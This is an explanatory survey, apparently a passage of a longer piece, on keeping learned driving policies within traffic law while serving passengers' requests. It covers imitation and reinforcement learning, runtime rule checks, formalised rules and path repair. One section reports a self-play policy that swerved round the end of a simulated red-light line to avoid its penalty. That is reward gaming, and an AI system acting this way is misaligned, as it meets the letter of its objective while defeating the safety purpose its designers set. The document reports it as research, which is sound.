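# Traffic law and passenger preferences as constraints on learned driving policies

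## Learned driving, traffic law and the passenger: the basic concepts

A learned driving policy is software that has learned, from recorded driving or by trial and error, to turn a car's sensor data into a planned path or directly into steering and throttle commands. Engineers wrote explicit rules for older, rule-based planners, such as stopping at a red light, but a learned policy may contain no such rules. InsideEVs reported that when Tesla demonstrated version 12 of its driving software, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said no line of code told the car to stop at a stop sign. Tesla had trained the system on video from millions of its cars, and the system mimicked their drivers. Whether a car with a learned policy obeys traffic law, or does what its passenger asks, therefore depends on how its makers trained the policy and what they built around it.

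### Imitation, and trial and error

Imitation learning is the standard way to train a single model that goes all the way from sensor data to driving, according to *RedLight-VLA* (2026), a paper on traffic lights and stop lines in such models. The training data consist of moments from a driving log, each paired with what an expert driver did next, and training adjusts the model until its output comes as close as possible to the expert's. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, begin this way. Their model is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes a camera image and text and returns throttle and steering values along with written reasoning. For the driving itself, training reduces the average squared distance between the model's controls and the expert's:

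error = (1/T) × Σ ‖predicted action − expert action‖²

where T is the number of recorded moments.

Traffic law does not appear in this expression. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model outputs only a speed, and that on a stretch of road with a 65 mph limit, half the recorded drivers did 65 and half did 75. The squared error is smallest at 70, so a model that outputs the legal speed of 65 would score worse than one that outputs 5 mph over the limit. More data from the same drivers would only make the estimate of 70 more precise.

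Makers can choose which drivers a network learns from. Tesla's *Article 39*, the company's evidence for an exemption from European rules, describes a network that imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans". But a careful driver may still keep up with traffic that is slightly over the limit. Tesla asks that its cars be allowed to exceed the detected speed limit to suit the traffic around them. In support, it offers 708 randomly selected samples of European driving in which the car was already above the detected limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, the car was at or below the median speed of the surrounding traffic. Because the samples include only driving above the limit, they cannot show how often the car speeds, but they do suggest that it keeps pace with other drivers rather than keeping to the posted limit.

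Most frames in a driving log, as *RedLight-VLA* notes, show smooth lane keeping at near-constant speed, so a model has few examples of moments that a traffic rule governs. The recorded path also omits the reason for the driver's actions, so the model cannot determine from the path alone whether the driver stopped for a red light or for the car in front.

Reinforcement learning can train a policy without an expert. The policy drives in a simulator and receives a numerical reward or penalty for the results, and training makes actions that lead to higher rewards more likely. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies on a map of the Estonian city of Tartu by letting up to 32 simulated vehicles drive among one another under the same policy. A vehicle received 0.25 points for reaching each waypoint on its route and lost points for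 collisions, leaving the road and crossing a stop line at a red light.

The policy was trained without human driving data, so it had no human violations to copy, but it developed its own. The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, and on test routes the policy sometimes swung into the oncoming lane and went round the end of the line without incurring a penalty. Sisask and colleagues attribute about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected to this manoeuvre; the rest came from their simulator and the test differing on when a car counts as running the light. They set no penalty for running stop signs because their map did not distinguish them from the more common yield signs. The policy stopped at stop signs only when another vehicle was approaching, and in 62% of 117 recorded stop-sign violations there was no other vehicle it needed to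 deal with.

Imitation and reinforcement learning are easy to combine. Dagda and colleagues train with imitation first, then with reinforcement learning, and include traffic rules in the reward because neither method checks compliance with the law by itself. Imitation measures agreement with the demonstrations, and reinforcement learning optimizes whatever reward it is given.

### Passengers and supervising drivers

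In many cars with a learned policy, a human is still the driver. The usual terms for how the human and the system share the driving come from SAE International's engineering standard *SAE J3016 (SEP2026)* (2026). At Level 2, the system helps with both steering and speed, but the driver must supervise continually and intervene when needed. At Level 3, the car drives, but a human must be ready to take over after an alert or an evident malfunction. At Level 4, the system drives by itself under defined conditions, and no human has to take over to keep the risk down.

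The level depends on the role that the design gives each party, whatever they actually do. Someone who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver, though a neglectful one. The level also does not measure skill. Tesla's FSD (Supervised) changes lanes, negotiates roundabouts and turns at junctions, but Tesla classifies it as Level 2 because the person at the wheel remains fully responsible for supervising it. Driverless and supervised systems are both spreading. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports a new driverless service on the Las Vegas Strip and a Ford hands-free system intended for a $28,350 electric pickup.

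A supervising driver who wants to go faster can press the accelerator and is still legally the driver. A passenger has no duty to drive or supervise. In a driverless car, a passenger who wants to change how the car drives has to send the software a request, and the software needs a way to reject it.

### The operational envelope

The "defined conditions" of Level 4 are called the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which an automated driving system is meant to work. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), summarising the 2021 edition of J3016, lists environmental, geographical and temporal limits, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. A robotaxi's ODD might include a city centre at night but exclude heavy snow.

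The operational design domain (ODD) defines where and when the car may drive, but not how it should behave there. In June 2022 more than half a dozen robotaxis stopped in the middle of a San Francisco street and blocked it for a couple of hours, until employees came and moved them. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, treat this as a failure inside the ODD, and conclude that a set of operating conditions always implies some expected behaviour, whether or not it is stated. For a car with passengers, it is therefore more useful to consider the operational envelope, which is the ODD together with the behaviour that the maker and the regulator permit inside it. For example, the ODD might include motorway driving in light rain, and the permitted behaviour might include keeping to 65 mph there.

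In shipping, the same term has a different, official meaning. ISO's *Ships and marine technology — Vocabulary related to autonomous ship systems* (ISO/TS 23860, 2022) defines the operational envelope as the conditions, and the related modes of human control, for which an autonomous ship system is designed. The definition includes events for which the designers have prepared a response that keeps the ship within the envelope. According to a note, ISO was inspired by the ODD in J3016 but chose another name because the envelope also covers operation under human control and relates differently to fallbacks. Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, had argued for including human control because they expected most autonomous ships to share control between people and automation.

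The ship definition was written with operators in mind, though. ISO lists four control modes for crew and remote-centre staff, ranging from monitoring to direct control of a single function, but none for passengers. Anyone who applies the definition to a driverless car will look for a human controller, whom the car may not have.

Aviation also distinguishes between what an aircraft can do and what its operator lets it do. Mishra and Palanisamy (2023), in *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility*, explain that the flight envelope marks the limits of speed, altitude and load that follow from the design and that the manufacturer certifies. The airline's operating envelope marks the limits within which it normally flies. Flight Safety Foundation's *Learning From All Operations* (2022) calls the flight envelope objective, meaning that it exists whether or not anyone understands it. An operating limit,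 by contrast, is a decision that could have been made differently. Likewise, a car that can hold its lane at 90 mph is not therefore permitted to do 70 in a 65 zone, and a passenger who asks for 70 is asking for a change in what the car is permitted to do.

### What passengers ask for

Passengers make three kinds of requests. The first kind is about where to go and when to stop, such as giving an address, changing the destination or asking to get out at the next corner. The second is about how the car drives, such as asking for a gentler ride or a longer gap to the car ahead. In the third, passengers ask the car to ignore one of its limits, for instance to exceed the speed limit because a flight leaves in forty minutes.

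Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026), in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, built a simulated car that takes spoken requests and sorts them into "fast", "comfort" and "stop". "Fast" means approaching the speed limit when that is safe, so it is a request about how the car drives. The penalty for exceeding the limit applies in both the fast and comfort modes, and the system has no command for suspending a limit. When a safety rule delays or overrules a passenger's request, a language model explains why.

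The same words can be a different kind of request depending on the situation, so the software has to consult the traffic rules before it can tell which kind it has received. "Go faster" concerns manner when the car is doing 55 in a 65 zone, but once the car has reached 65, it is a request to suspend the limit. "Stop here" is harmless beside an empty kerb but not on streetcar tracks. Thieme and colleagues recount that in September 2022 a robotaxi stopped on a San Francisco streetcar line and held up 140 streetcar passengers for seven minutes.

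An override here is an instruction that replaces the car's own choice or suspends one of its limits. The term has a different meaning in aviation. Mishra and Palanisamy quote the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's category of "overridable" AI, in which a supervising human may overrule the system when safety or security requires it. A passenger who is running late does not supervise the car and wants to override it to save time.

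### A constraint or a price

An engineer who has to weigh a passenger's wishes against the law can write the problem in two ways. Let B(a) be the benefit of an action *a* to the passenger, and V(a) the amount by which the action breaks a rule, which is zero when it breaks none. Under a hard constraint the car solves

maximise B(a) subject to V(a) = 0.

Under a penalty with weight *w* it solves

maximise B(a) − w × V(a).

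In their survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) find that planners enforce some rules as inequalities, such as a minimum distance to the car ahead. Planners attach a penalty to breaking other rules, which may be relaxed under certain conditions.

Suppose a road has a limit of 65 mph, a late passenger values each extra mph at 1, and the penalty is 1.2 for every mph over the limit. Driving at 70 mph instead of 65 gains the passenger 5 but incurs a penalty of 6, so the car does best to stay at 65. Then the passenger learns that the check-in desk is about to close, and each extra mph becomes worth 2. The gain at 70 rises to 10 while the penalty stays at 6, so the car now does better at 70 than at 65.

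| Speed | Penalty | Net score when each mph is worth 1 | Net score when each mph is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 mph | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 mph | 6 | −1 | +4 |
| 75 mph | 12 | −2 | +8 |

The hard constraint gives 65 mph in both cases, because it doesn't allow 70 or 75. Under the penalty, the urgent passenger's car would not stay at 70, because each further mph adds a net 0.8. It would accelerate until something else limited it. A penalty of this form works only while its weight exceeds the value of an extra mph to the passenger, and once that value is higher, the penalty doesn't limit speed at all.

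A penalty that grows with the square of the excess speed removes the incentive for large violations but always leaves an incentive for a small one. The best speed is then b/(2w) above the limit, where *b* is the value of one mph and *w* is the penalty weight. With the same weight of 1.2, that is about 0.4 mph for the first passenger and 0.8 mph for the urgent one.

A designer can also stop rewarding speed above the speed limit. In the reward that Braoui and colleagues use, the speed term rises in proportion to speed, twice as steeply in fast mode as in comfort mode, but becomes a fixed penalty as soon as the car exceeds the limit. Under this term, urgency changes how the car drives below the limit but adds no reward for exceeding it.

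A scoring scheme can trade traffic rules off against other goals even if its designers didn't intend it to. Dagda and colleagues score each applicable rule +1 if the action satisfies it and −1 if it does not, average the scores, add a small bonus for compliance, and subtract the squared deviation from the expert's controls. With three applicable rules, breaking one lowers the total by about 0.68. Departing from the expert's throttle by more than 0.83, on a scale from 0 to 1, lowers it by more than that. The total can therefore favor copying an expert's bad habit over obeying a traffic rule, though deviations this large are presumably rare.

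Hard constraints still have drawbacks. If every action open to the car breaks some rule, the constrained problem has no solution. Manas and colleagues give the example of a car that has to cross a line to avoid an obstacle. Such conflicts are one reason some researchers rank the rules by priority. A hard constraint is also only as good as its measure of violation. Even under an absolute ban on crossing the red line, the policy trained in Tartu could have driven round the end of it, because the simulator did not count that manoeuvre as a violation.

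### Where the disagreements lie

Proposals for making a learned policy both lawful and responsive to the passenger fall into five positions. The first leaves the policy unchanged and adds a runtime check, a separate program that tests each planned motion against the rules while the car drives and corrects or replaces any that break them. The second trains the policy to follow the law. The third would let the car break certain rules when obeying them is dangerous or impossible. The fourth would adapt the driving to the passenger's taste, strictly within the law, and the fifth would give the passenger more authority over the car's limits. Proponents of these positions disagree about whether driving models follow the instructions they should and refuse the ones they should not, whether the automated cars already on the road obey traffic law, and who is responsible when a car does not.

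## Checking the learned policy against traffic law while it drives

The learned policy proposes a path for the next few seconds, and a runtime check compares that path with traffic law before it reaches the car's controls. A strict check is a hard constraint, so a passenger who is running late can influence which path the policy proposes, but the check will block any path that is unlawful.

### Why keep the law outside the model

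Traffic law changes, and some rules last only a few weeks. During the 2022 Winter Olympics, for example, Beijing reserved certain lanes for people taking part in the Games. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2022) point out in *Road Traffic Law Adaptive Decision-making for Self-Driving Vehicles* that a trained policy holds its knowledge of the law implicitly, in the weights of a neural network. Engineers cannot find one provision in the weights and amend it, and retraining the network for a temporary rule is hardly worthwhile. If a check outside the network applies the law, they can add the temporary rule to that check as one formula.

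Liu and colleagues tried this in simulation with a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which had no information about the Olympic lane. When the car came up behind a slower one, the policy selected a move left into the reserved lane. The check detected the violation before the car changed lanes and handed control to a backup policy, a conventional planner that needs no training. The backup policy generated eight candidate paths and discarded the unlawful and unsafe ones. It then selected the remaining path that was closest to the recommended speed, and the car passed on the right.

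People can also read and dispute a written rule. *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a joint project of a Chinese Ministry of Public Security research institute and Huawei, proposes that authorities and manufacturers use the same formulas. The manufacturer would run them in the car, and the authority would run them on recorded trips. After a violation, an investigator could see which formula let the path through and which thresholds it contained.

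The third advantage of an outside check is that some of its properties can be proved mathematically. *No More Traffic Tickets* (Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim, that a car's compliance "can be fully controlled" unless other road users break the rules. How far this claim holds depends on how engineers turn the text of a law into a corrected path.

### From a legal provision to a formula

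Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023) warn in *Legal Decision-making for Highway Automated Driving* that cars built mainly to avoid collisions confuse human drivers and lose their trust. This is a reason to check legal rules too, although checking only for collisions would be simpler. Some legal rules are nearly as easy to encode. According to Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, planners have traditionally represented speed limits and traffic lights as obstacles in space and time, so a red light is treated like a wall across the lane that disappears on green. This works for static rules but does not scale to rules about how several vehicles behave towards one another. For those, researchers turned to temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold always, eventually or until something else happens.

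Take the red-light provision in Article 38 of China's road traffic regulations. It forbids passing on red, but lets vehicles turn right if they do not hinder anyone. Before a program can apply it, someone has to decide where "at the light" begins and what counts as stopping. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024), in *REDriver*, use a formalisation in which a car is at the light when it is within 2 metres of the stop line or junction, and it has stopped when its speed is below 0.5 metres per second. Measurable statements like these, true or false at any given moment, are called predicates. The formula then links them:

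always (red light, and within 2 m of the line or junction, and not turning right → within 3 seconds, speed below 0.5 m/s)

A further clause covers right turns: if no vehicle or pedestrian with priority is near, the car must get moving within 2 seconds.

Most formalised traffic rules have the form "always, if the situation arises, then the requirement holds". Some depend on earlier events. Lin, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis*, use a German stop-sign rule under which a car may cross the stop line only after standing still in front of it (for 3 seconds in their tests). Others need "until", as in an example from Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving*, where a car must slow down for a pedestrian on the road until the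 pedestrian reaches the sidewalk. The traffic code alone may not give enough detail. Mehdipour and colleagues report that the formalised German motorway rules also draw on the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and on court decisions.

A formula can seem correct but misstate the law. Wan and colleagues formalise a Chinese rule against changing lanes twice in succession in the same direction, and set the minimum interval at 10 seconds. A car that moves left, then right, then left again within 10 seconds does not break this rule, because the move to the right interrupts the sequence. An obvious formula, which checks only whether a car crossing to the left has already done so in the previous 10 seconds, would wrongly count this as a violation.

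To catch such errors, Wan and colleagues write each rule a second time as a state machine, a diagram of the situations a car can be in and the moves between them. Software compares the two versions over every possible sequence of moves within a set period. It flagged the faulty draft and, for the corrected formula, found no disagreement in 16,666,625 states. The comparison misses an error if the drafter misreads the law the same way in both versions.

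### How far a path is from breaking a rule

A yes-or-no verdict is enough to reject a path, but to repair one, the program has to know how badly it fails. Robustness is the signed margin by which a path satisfies a rule: positive if the path obeys it and negative if it does not. Suppose the limit is 50 km/h and the policy plans speeds of 46, 49 and 53 km/h at three successive moments. The margins are 4, 1 and −3. The limit applies at every moment, so the path scores the smallest of them:

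robustness = min(50 − 46, 50 − 49, 50 − 53) = min(4, 1, −3) = −3

The average margin is positive, about 0.7, so this path would have passed a check based on the average. With the minimum, driving slowly earlier does not make up for speeding later.

The same arithmetic applies to whole formulas. The margin for two rules joined by "and" is the lower of their margins, and the margin for two alternatives joined by "or" is the higher. "Eventually" takes the highest margin over time, and "not" reverses the sign. Researchers have also used robustness as a reward in training.

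Margins come in different units, which makes them hard to compare. If a path is 3 km/h too fast and 2 metres too close to the car ahead, its score is −3, which treats the speeding as the worse fault, though there is no legal or physical basis for comparing the two numbers. Lin and colleagues therefore measure robustness as a proportion. From recorded traffic scenes, they sample possible future states of the car, 1,500 in their tests, and count how many satisfy the predicate. If the predicate holds now and 1,200 of the 1,500 samples satisfy it, its robustness is 0.8. If it fails now and 1,200 samples violate it, its robustness is −0.8. Statistical models trained on these results estimate the robustness while the car drives.

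### Repairing the path

REDriver repairs a path by changing as little of it as possible. Sun and colleagues built it for Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, and give the example of a car 44 metres from a stop line at a traffic light that will soon turn red. Apollo's plan puts the car 8.15 metres short of the line after six seconds and 0.75 metres past it after eight, when the light is red. REDriver steps through the plan until the robustness drops below a chosen level of caution, set to 10 here. That happens at six seconds, when the robustness is 6.15, which is the remaining 8.15 metres minus the 2 metres in the rule.

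The program then calculates how much the robustness changes with each quantity the car controls. The distances to the stop line and to the junction have the largest effect, each adding 0.5 to the robustness per metre. To raise the robustness from 6.15 to 10, REDriver moves the planned position back by 3.85 ÷ 0.5 = 7.7 metres. The robustness overshoots to 13.85 because moving the car back increases both distances at once.

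One weakness is that REDriver leaves the rest of the plan unchanged, so in this example the position at eight seconds is still beyond the line. The car stops lawfully only if REDriver keeps correcting each new plan that Apollo issues. Sun and colleagues prove that a repair always increases the margin, but not that the repaired path is lawful. They also do not model how a change in position should affect speed or steering, because that would amount to rebuilding the planner.

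In return, REDriver is fast, taking less than 2.5 milliseconds on average and never more than 12. Sun and colleagues tested it in simulation at three junctions where Apollo was known to violate Article 38, with 100 runs for each of 13 caution levels between 0 and 1.2.

| Junction | Lawful runs, Apollo alone | With REDriver, best caution level | With REDriver, worst caution level |
|---|---|---|---|
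| Double-lined junction | 40 of 100 | 99 of 100 | 73 of 100 |
| Single-direction junction | 18 of 100 | 96 of 100 | 24 of 100 |
| T-junction | 45 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 39 of 100 |

The best column overstates how well REDriver would perform in practice, because nobody knows the best level of caution before running the tests, and too much caution made REDriver change plans that needed no fixing. At the first two junctions, Apollo often broke the law by failing to go on green, which a check for collisions alone would have missed. At the T-junction, heavy traffic sometimes triggered Apollo's emergency stop, which overrides the planned path, so repairing the path had no effect.

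Lin and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich aim for a stronger guarantee, which requires more computation. Their method first finds when the planned path would break a rule, which is 3.0 seconds ahead in their stop-sign example. An "if–then" rule can be satisfied in several ways: the car may stay behind the line, it may already have stopped, or there may be no stop sign. A satisfiability solver, a program that searches for true or false values that make a logical formula true, selects one of these options at a time, starting with those that robustness suggests are easiest to change. In the example, the first option concerned the past, which no manoeuvre can alter, and the second was to keep the stop line in front of the car.

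The program next works out the latest moment the car can still achieve this, here by braking fully 2.4 seconds ahead, and keeps the original path up to that point. For the time after that point, reachability analysis computes all the positions and speeds the car could reach while obeying the rule. If there are none, the solver has to propose something else. Otherwise, an optimiser looks for a smooth path within that set. The set is slightly too large because computing it exactly would take too long, so the program checks the finished path against the rule again and discards it if it fails.

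Lin and colleagues tested the method on 150 traffic scenes recorded by drones in Germany. In each scene, a driver broke a rule. The method therefore had to repair the paths of human drivers, which resemble those a policy trained by imitation might produce. The table gives the share of violations for which each method, including two planners that start from scratch, found a lawful path.

| Method | Safe distance and speed limit | Stop line | Priority at junctions |
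|---|---|---|---|
| Path repair | 98.5% | 98.9% | 75.0% |
| New plan by mixed-integer optimisation | 97.7% | 69.7% | 33.3% |
| New plan by sampling candidate paths | 98.4% | 67.0% | 32.4% |

Repair took 114 milliseconds on average, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 1.6 metres. The group also installed the software in a Volkswagen van whose planner did not account for formalised traffic rules. The van stopped just before a marked stop line, but it waited about five seconds instead of the required three because the sensor software was slowing the computer down. The test shows that the method can run on a real vehicle, but a single stop line does not show how often it would fail in traffic.

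### Perception and prediction

All of these programs work on a description of the scene, and an error in that description can disable a rule without warning. The rule "if there is a stop sign, then stop" is automatically satisfied when the description contains no stop sign, so if the cameras miss the sign, the check passes a path that runs straight through. Sun and colleagues assume accurate sensor data. Wan and colleagues point out that even an error of about 10 centimetres in the car's position can be enough to misjudge whether a tyre has crossed a lane line.

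According to Mehdipour and colleagues, a proof about a mathematical model of a car applies to the real car only if it covers every source of uncertainty. For example, a program unsure whether an object is a pedestrian or a parked vehicle would have to find a path that is acceptable in either case. In 2023, they found that most work dealt with one source at a time, such as the future movements of other road users or vehicles hidden from view.

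Prediction involves a trade-off between safety and progress. Liu and colleagues assume that a separate module supplies the true future of the scene, which no real module can do. A car could instead allow for everything the surrounding vehicles are physically able to do, but it would then hardly move in dense traffic. Defenders usually assume that other drivers will obey the law, which explains the exception in the claim by Althoff and colleagues. One approach that Mehdipour and colleagues describe also allows for reasonably foreseeable unlawful behaviour.

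REDriver uses Apollo's planned path, its list of nearby vehicles and its predictions of what they will do. A learned policy may produce none of these if it is a single network that turns camera images directly into throttle and steering, like the model of Dagda and colleagues. Its maker would then have to build a separate perception system for the check and calculate where the commands would take the car. One advantage is that the separate system would not necessarily make the same mistakes as the policy. Of the systems described here, only the one by Liu and colleagues ran with a trained policy, in scenes with only one other vehicle.

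### Computing time and the fallback path

Formalised rules have to cover every situation, so they are long and take time to evaluate. In *Efficiently Ensuring Traffic Rule Compliance of Motion Plans by Incorporating Scenario Knowledge*, Lercher, Reisenberg and Althoff (2025) shorten the rules to suit the current scene. If nobody is approaching from the right, the rule that traffic from the right goes first is satisfied whatever the car does, so the program can drop it. They prove that a path the car could drive satisfies the shortened formula exactly when it satisfies the original.

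In 200 recorded motorway scenes, checking a batch of 100 candidate paths was 5.8 times faster on average with the shortened rules. The shortened rules helped reachability analysis more. With the full rules, the analysis failed to finish within 20 seconds in 124 of the 200 scenes, but with the shortened rules it finished in all but three of those 124. The delays are still long for a moving car. The plans covered only 2.4 seconds of driving, and the slowest completed analysis with the shortened rules took 9.0 seconds on a laptop running prototype software.

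Lercher and colleagues reply that safety does not depend on finishing the computation in time. In every planning cycle, the car also prepares and verifies a fail-safe path, which usually brings it to a stop. If the next cycle produces no acceptable plan in time, the car follows that path. The argument works like a proof by induction: the car starts at a safe standstill and then only follows plans for which it has a verified fail-safe path. A slow computer can therefore make the car stop more often, but the car remains safe as long as its assumptions about other road users hold.

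The same fallback works when no lawful path exists. In some of the German scenes, the car was already in a state where every possible path broke a rule. In others, a lawful path may have existed, but Lin and colleagues' method missed it because of its approximations. This happened most with the priority rule, where a quarter of the repairs failed. The car could then follow a fail-safe path or one that breaks the rules as little as possible. The second option requires deciding which rules the car may break.

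Liu and colleagues handle the problem by storing the last lawful path. If neither the trained policy nor the backup policy produces a lawful path, the car follows the stored one until one of them does. Their proof that this always works requires every stored path to end in a state from which the backup policy can continue lawfully. They concede that calculating all such states is usually intractable, so they end each path with the car inside its lane, at a legal speed and not moving sideways, which they say is enough for most laws.

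A safe stop may still be unlawful. In June 2022, for example, stopped robotaxis blocked a San Francisco street. Mehdipour and colleagues describe a method whose fail-safe path leads to a designated safe area instead of stopping the car wherever it is. Such a path is harder to guarantee, because the car needs a safe area within reach at all times.

### Vague terms and differences between jurisdictions

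A program can enforce a threshold exactly but cannot determine whether the threshold is right. Chinese law requires an overtaking driver to leave a necessary safe distance before moving back into the original lane. Liu and colleagues tested three readings of this rule: a fixed 12 metres, 18 metres minus 1.5 metres for each metre per second of speed difference, and the longer of those two distances. If the overtaking car is 2 metres per second faster, the readings require 12, 15 and 15 metres respectively. If it is 6 metres per second faster, they require 12, 9 and 12 metres, so a driver who leaves 10 metres complies with the second reading but breaches the other two. The check enforced each reading without any change to the trained policy.

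Defenders of written thresholds can answer that a written threshold at least makes the choice visible. A trained network also returns to its lane at some particular distance, but nobody chose that distance and nobody can look it up. Wan and colleagues add that whoever issues a digital rule can make it stricter or more lenient by changing one number. This is a good answer for distances and intervals, but a weaker one for a word such as "reasonable", because what is reasonable depends on circumstances that no drafter can list in advance. Mehdipour and colleagues note that even for something as concrete as passing a pedestrian, it is not obvious which combinations of distance and speed would feel safe to the pedestrian.

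They suggest learning such values from data on good driving. But if most drivers pass pedestrians too closely, a threshold fitted to their behaviour will let the policy do the same, even though the outside check was meant to correct such habits.

Traffic rules also differ between and within countries. Researchers have formalised parts of German and Chinese law, and Prakken (2017), in *On Making Autonomous Vehicles Respect Traffic Law*, assessed three designs for law-abiding cars against the challenges of Dutch law. In principle, an outside check handles borders well because the car can load a different set of formulas without changing the policy. But someone has to write each set and keep it up to date. In 2023, Mehdipour and colleagues called the automatic translation of plain-English traffic codes "a very daunting task", and someone still has to verify that the formulas match the law, however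 they are drafted.

The difficulty is clearest in the United States, where states and localities have their own traffic codes. Developers want cars that work seamlessly across the country, according to the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) chapter *Needs for Traffic Regulation Data in Automated Driving System Development*. In a draft plan based on work up to January 2021, FHWA examined what it would take for state and local officials and automated driving specialists to build a shared database of traffic laws that automated cars could use.

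## Training the policy to follow traffic law

Some researchers build traffic law into training so that the policy proposes lawful driving to begin with. A check outside the policy, by contrast, needs a machine-readable rule for every situation and jurisdiction, and it acts only after the policy has proposed something unlawful.

### Why train the law into the policy

A trained policy can prepare for a rule before the rule applies. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025) describes a car overtaking a long truck on a two-lane road with a no-overtaking sign further ahead. The car's planner looks two seconds ahead, and until the sign is within that range, staying in the left lane breaks no rule, so the planner stays there. By then, the car may have no room either to pass the truck or to drop back behind it. In that case, a runtime check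 cannot repair the path, because no lawful path is left. A policy that has learned how such situations end can return to the right lane earlier.

Engineers could instead extend the check further into the future, but the analysis by Lercher and colleagues could already take longer to run than the few seconds of driving it covered.

Training may also help where the written rules are incomplete or the car misses a sign. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulated test covering 34 Russian traffic signs and trains a planner to obey them. The planner was then tested with each sign shown only as an unidentified object by the road. It still complied in all 20 crosswalk scenes, because it could respond to the road markings and the pedestrians. Over all 580 scenes, however, compliance fell from 90.3% to 28.9%. A one-way street, for example, looks much like any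 other street without its sign.

The same test allows a rough comparison between training and outside constraints. Smirnova and colleagues tested three versions of PlanT-2, a learned planner: the released version, one with outside constraints that forced actions such as hard braking before a stop line, and one trained further on lawful driving.

| Version of PlanT-2 | Obeyed the sign and reached the destination | Collided |
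|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.9% | 43.3% |
| With outside constraints | 67.3% | 28.5% |
| After further training | 72.3% | 12.0% |

The original did badly partly because it had no access to the signs. The seven other standard planners also lacked access and scored between 2.9% and 9.0%. The second and third rows make a more informative comparison, which favours training, especially on collisions. But the trained version learned from the best drives of eight different planners, so it may just have learned to drive better in general. On signs about priority, the constrained version scored 82.6% against the trained version's 57.2%, and the best constrained planner reached 80.0% overall.

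All the lawful drives used for training came from planners with outside constraints, so someone still had to write the rules down, though the finished policy doesn't need the written rules while it drives.

### Ways to add rules to training

In *Plan-R1*, Tang, Kan and colleagues (2025) try to remove the undesirable behavior that a planner learns by imitating drivers. They first train a model to predict what drivers do, then use reinforcement learning to align it with explicit principles such as safety, comfort and compliance with rules.

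*RedLight-VLA* describes a training method that still imitates recorded drivers but gives more weight to braking and pulling away at junctions. It also adds outputs for the state of the traffic light and the stop line. The car overshot the stop line at a red light in 6.8% of cases, only slightly less than the 7.3% for an otherwise identical model. Because the method trains the policy to copy the recorded drivers, it can correct the neglect of rare moments but not bad habits in the data.

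*Hydra-MDP++* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a planner on rule-based scores for the paths it considers, as well as on human drives. The scores come from NAVSIM, a benchmark that tests short planned paths on recorded scenes. This training makes the planner better at what the benchmark measures, but it does not teach any traffic rule that the benchmark leaves out.

With reinforcement learning, the designer can attach a penalty to a violation. *MTA-RL* (2026) deducts 100 points for running a red light or a stop sign. Because the penalty comes only after the mistake, training has to identify which earlier action led to it. *MTA-RL* therefore adds a smaller reward term, based on the distance to the stopping point, to encourage slowing down in advance.

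Such rewards must also discourage needless stops, since a car could otherwise avoid violations by standing still. Braoui and colleagues, whose simulated car also takes passengers' requests, reward correct stops and penalise stops without a reason. They found that rewards based on distance did not produce reliable stops, so they added a "virtual leader", an imaginary vehicle ahead that the car has to follow and stop behind.

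### Turning the UK Highway Code into a reward

Dagda and colleagues, at the University of Surrey and George Washington University, derived the reward from the text of the law. They first trained the model to imitate an automated driving program, using about 20,000 images from the CARLA driving simulator. They then refined the model with three checks based on the UK Highway Code.

For each image, a separate vision-language model, whose weights stay fixed, lists facts about the scene, such as whether the road is wet or a pedestrian is waiting to cross. A reasoning program applies rules written in first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties. It works out which rules apply and which thresholds to use:

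permitted speed = min(limit for road layout, for nearby road users, for weather, for visibility)

required distance = normal stopping distance × max(factor for traffic, for visibility, for road surface, for vehicle)

If the road layout allows 30 mph but the weather only 20, the permitted speed is 20. If traffic requires 1.5 times the normal distance and a wet road requires twice, the car must keep twice the distance, because only the largest factor counts. These numbers are illustrative. Dagda and colleagues had to choose the actual values because the Highway Code mostly gives advice in words. The third check, on yielding, requires the car to begin slowing down for people crossing or waiting to cross a road it is turning into or out of, people at zebra and similar crossings, and pedestrians at signalled crossings when the car's light is red.

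The policy outputs a throttle and steering command, which is neither lawful nor unlawful by itself. A simple motion model therefore predicts the car's state a short time after each command, and the rule checks apply to that predicted state. The reward, described earlier, is the average of the rule scores (+1 or −1), plus a bonus of up to 0.05, minus the squared deviation from the expert's action. A rule that does not apply scores 0 and does not count toward the average.

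The training method compares actions within a group. For every image it samples four actions close to the policy's current choice and makes those that beat the group's average more likely. Suppose the speed and yielding rules both apply, and all four actions respect the speed rule:

| Action | Slows for the pedestrian? | Rule score | Squared deviation from expert | Reward | Compared with group average |
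|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 1.05 | 0.10 | 0.95 | +0.52 |
| B | Yes | 1.05 | 0.30 | 0.75 | +0.32 |
| C | No | 0.025 | 0.02 | 0.005 | −0.43 |
| D | No | 0.025 | 0 | 0.025 | −0.41 |

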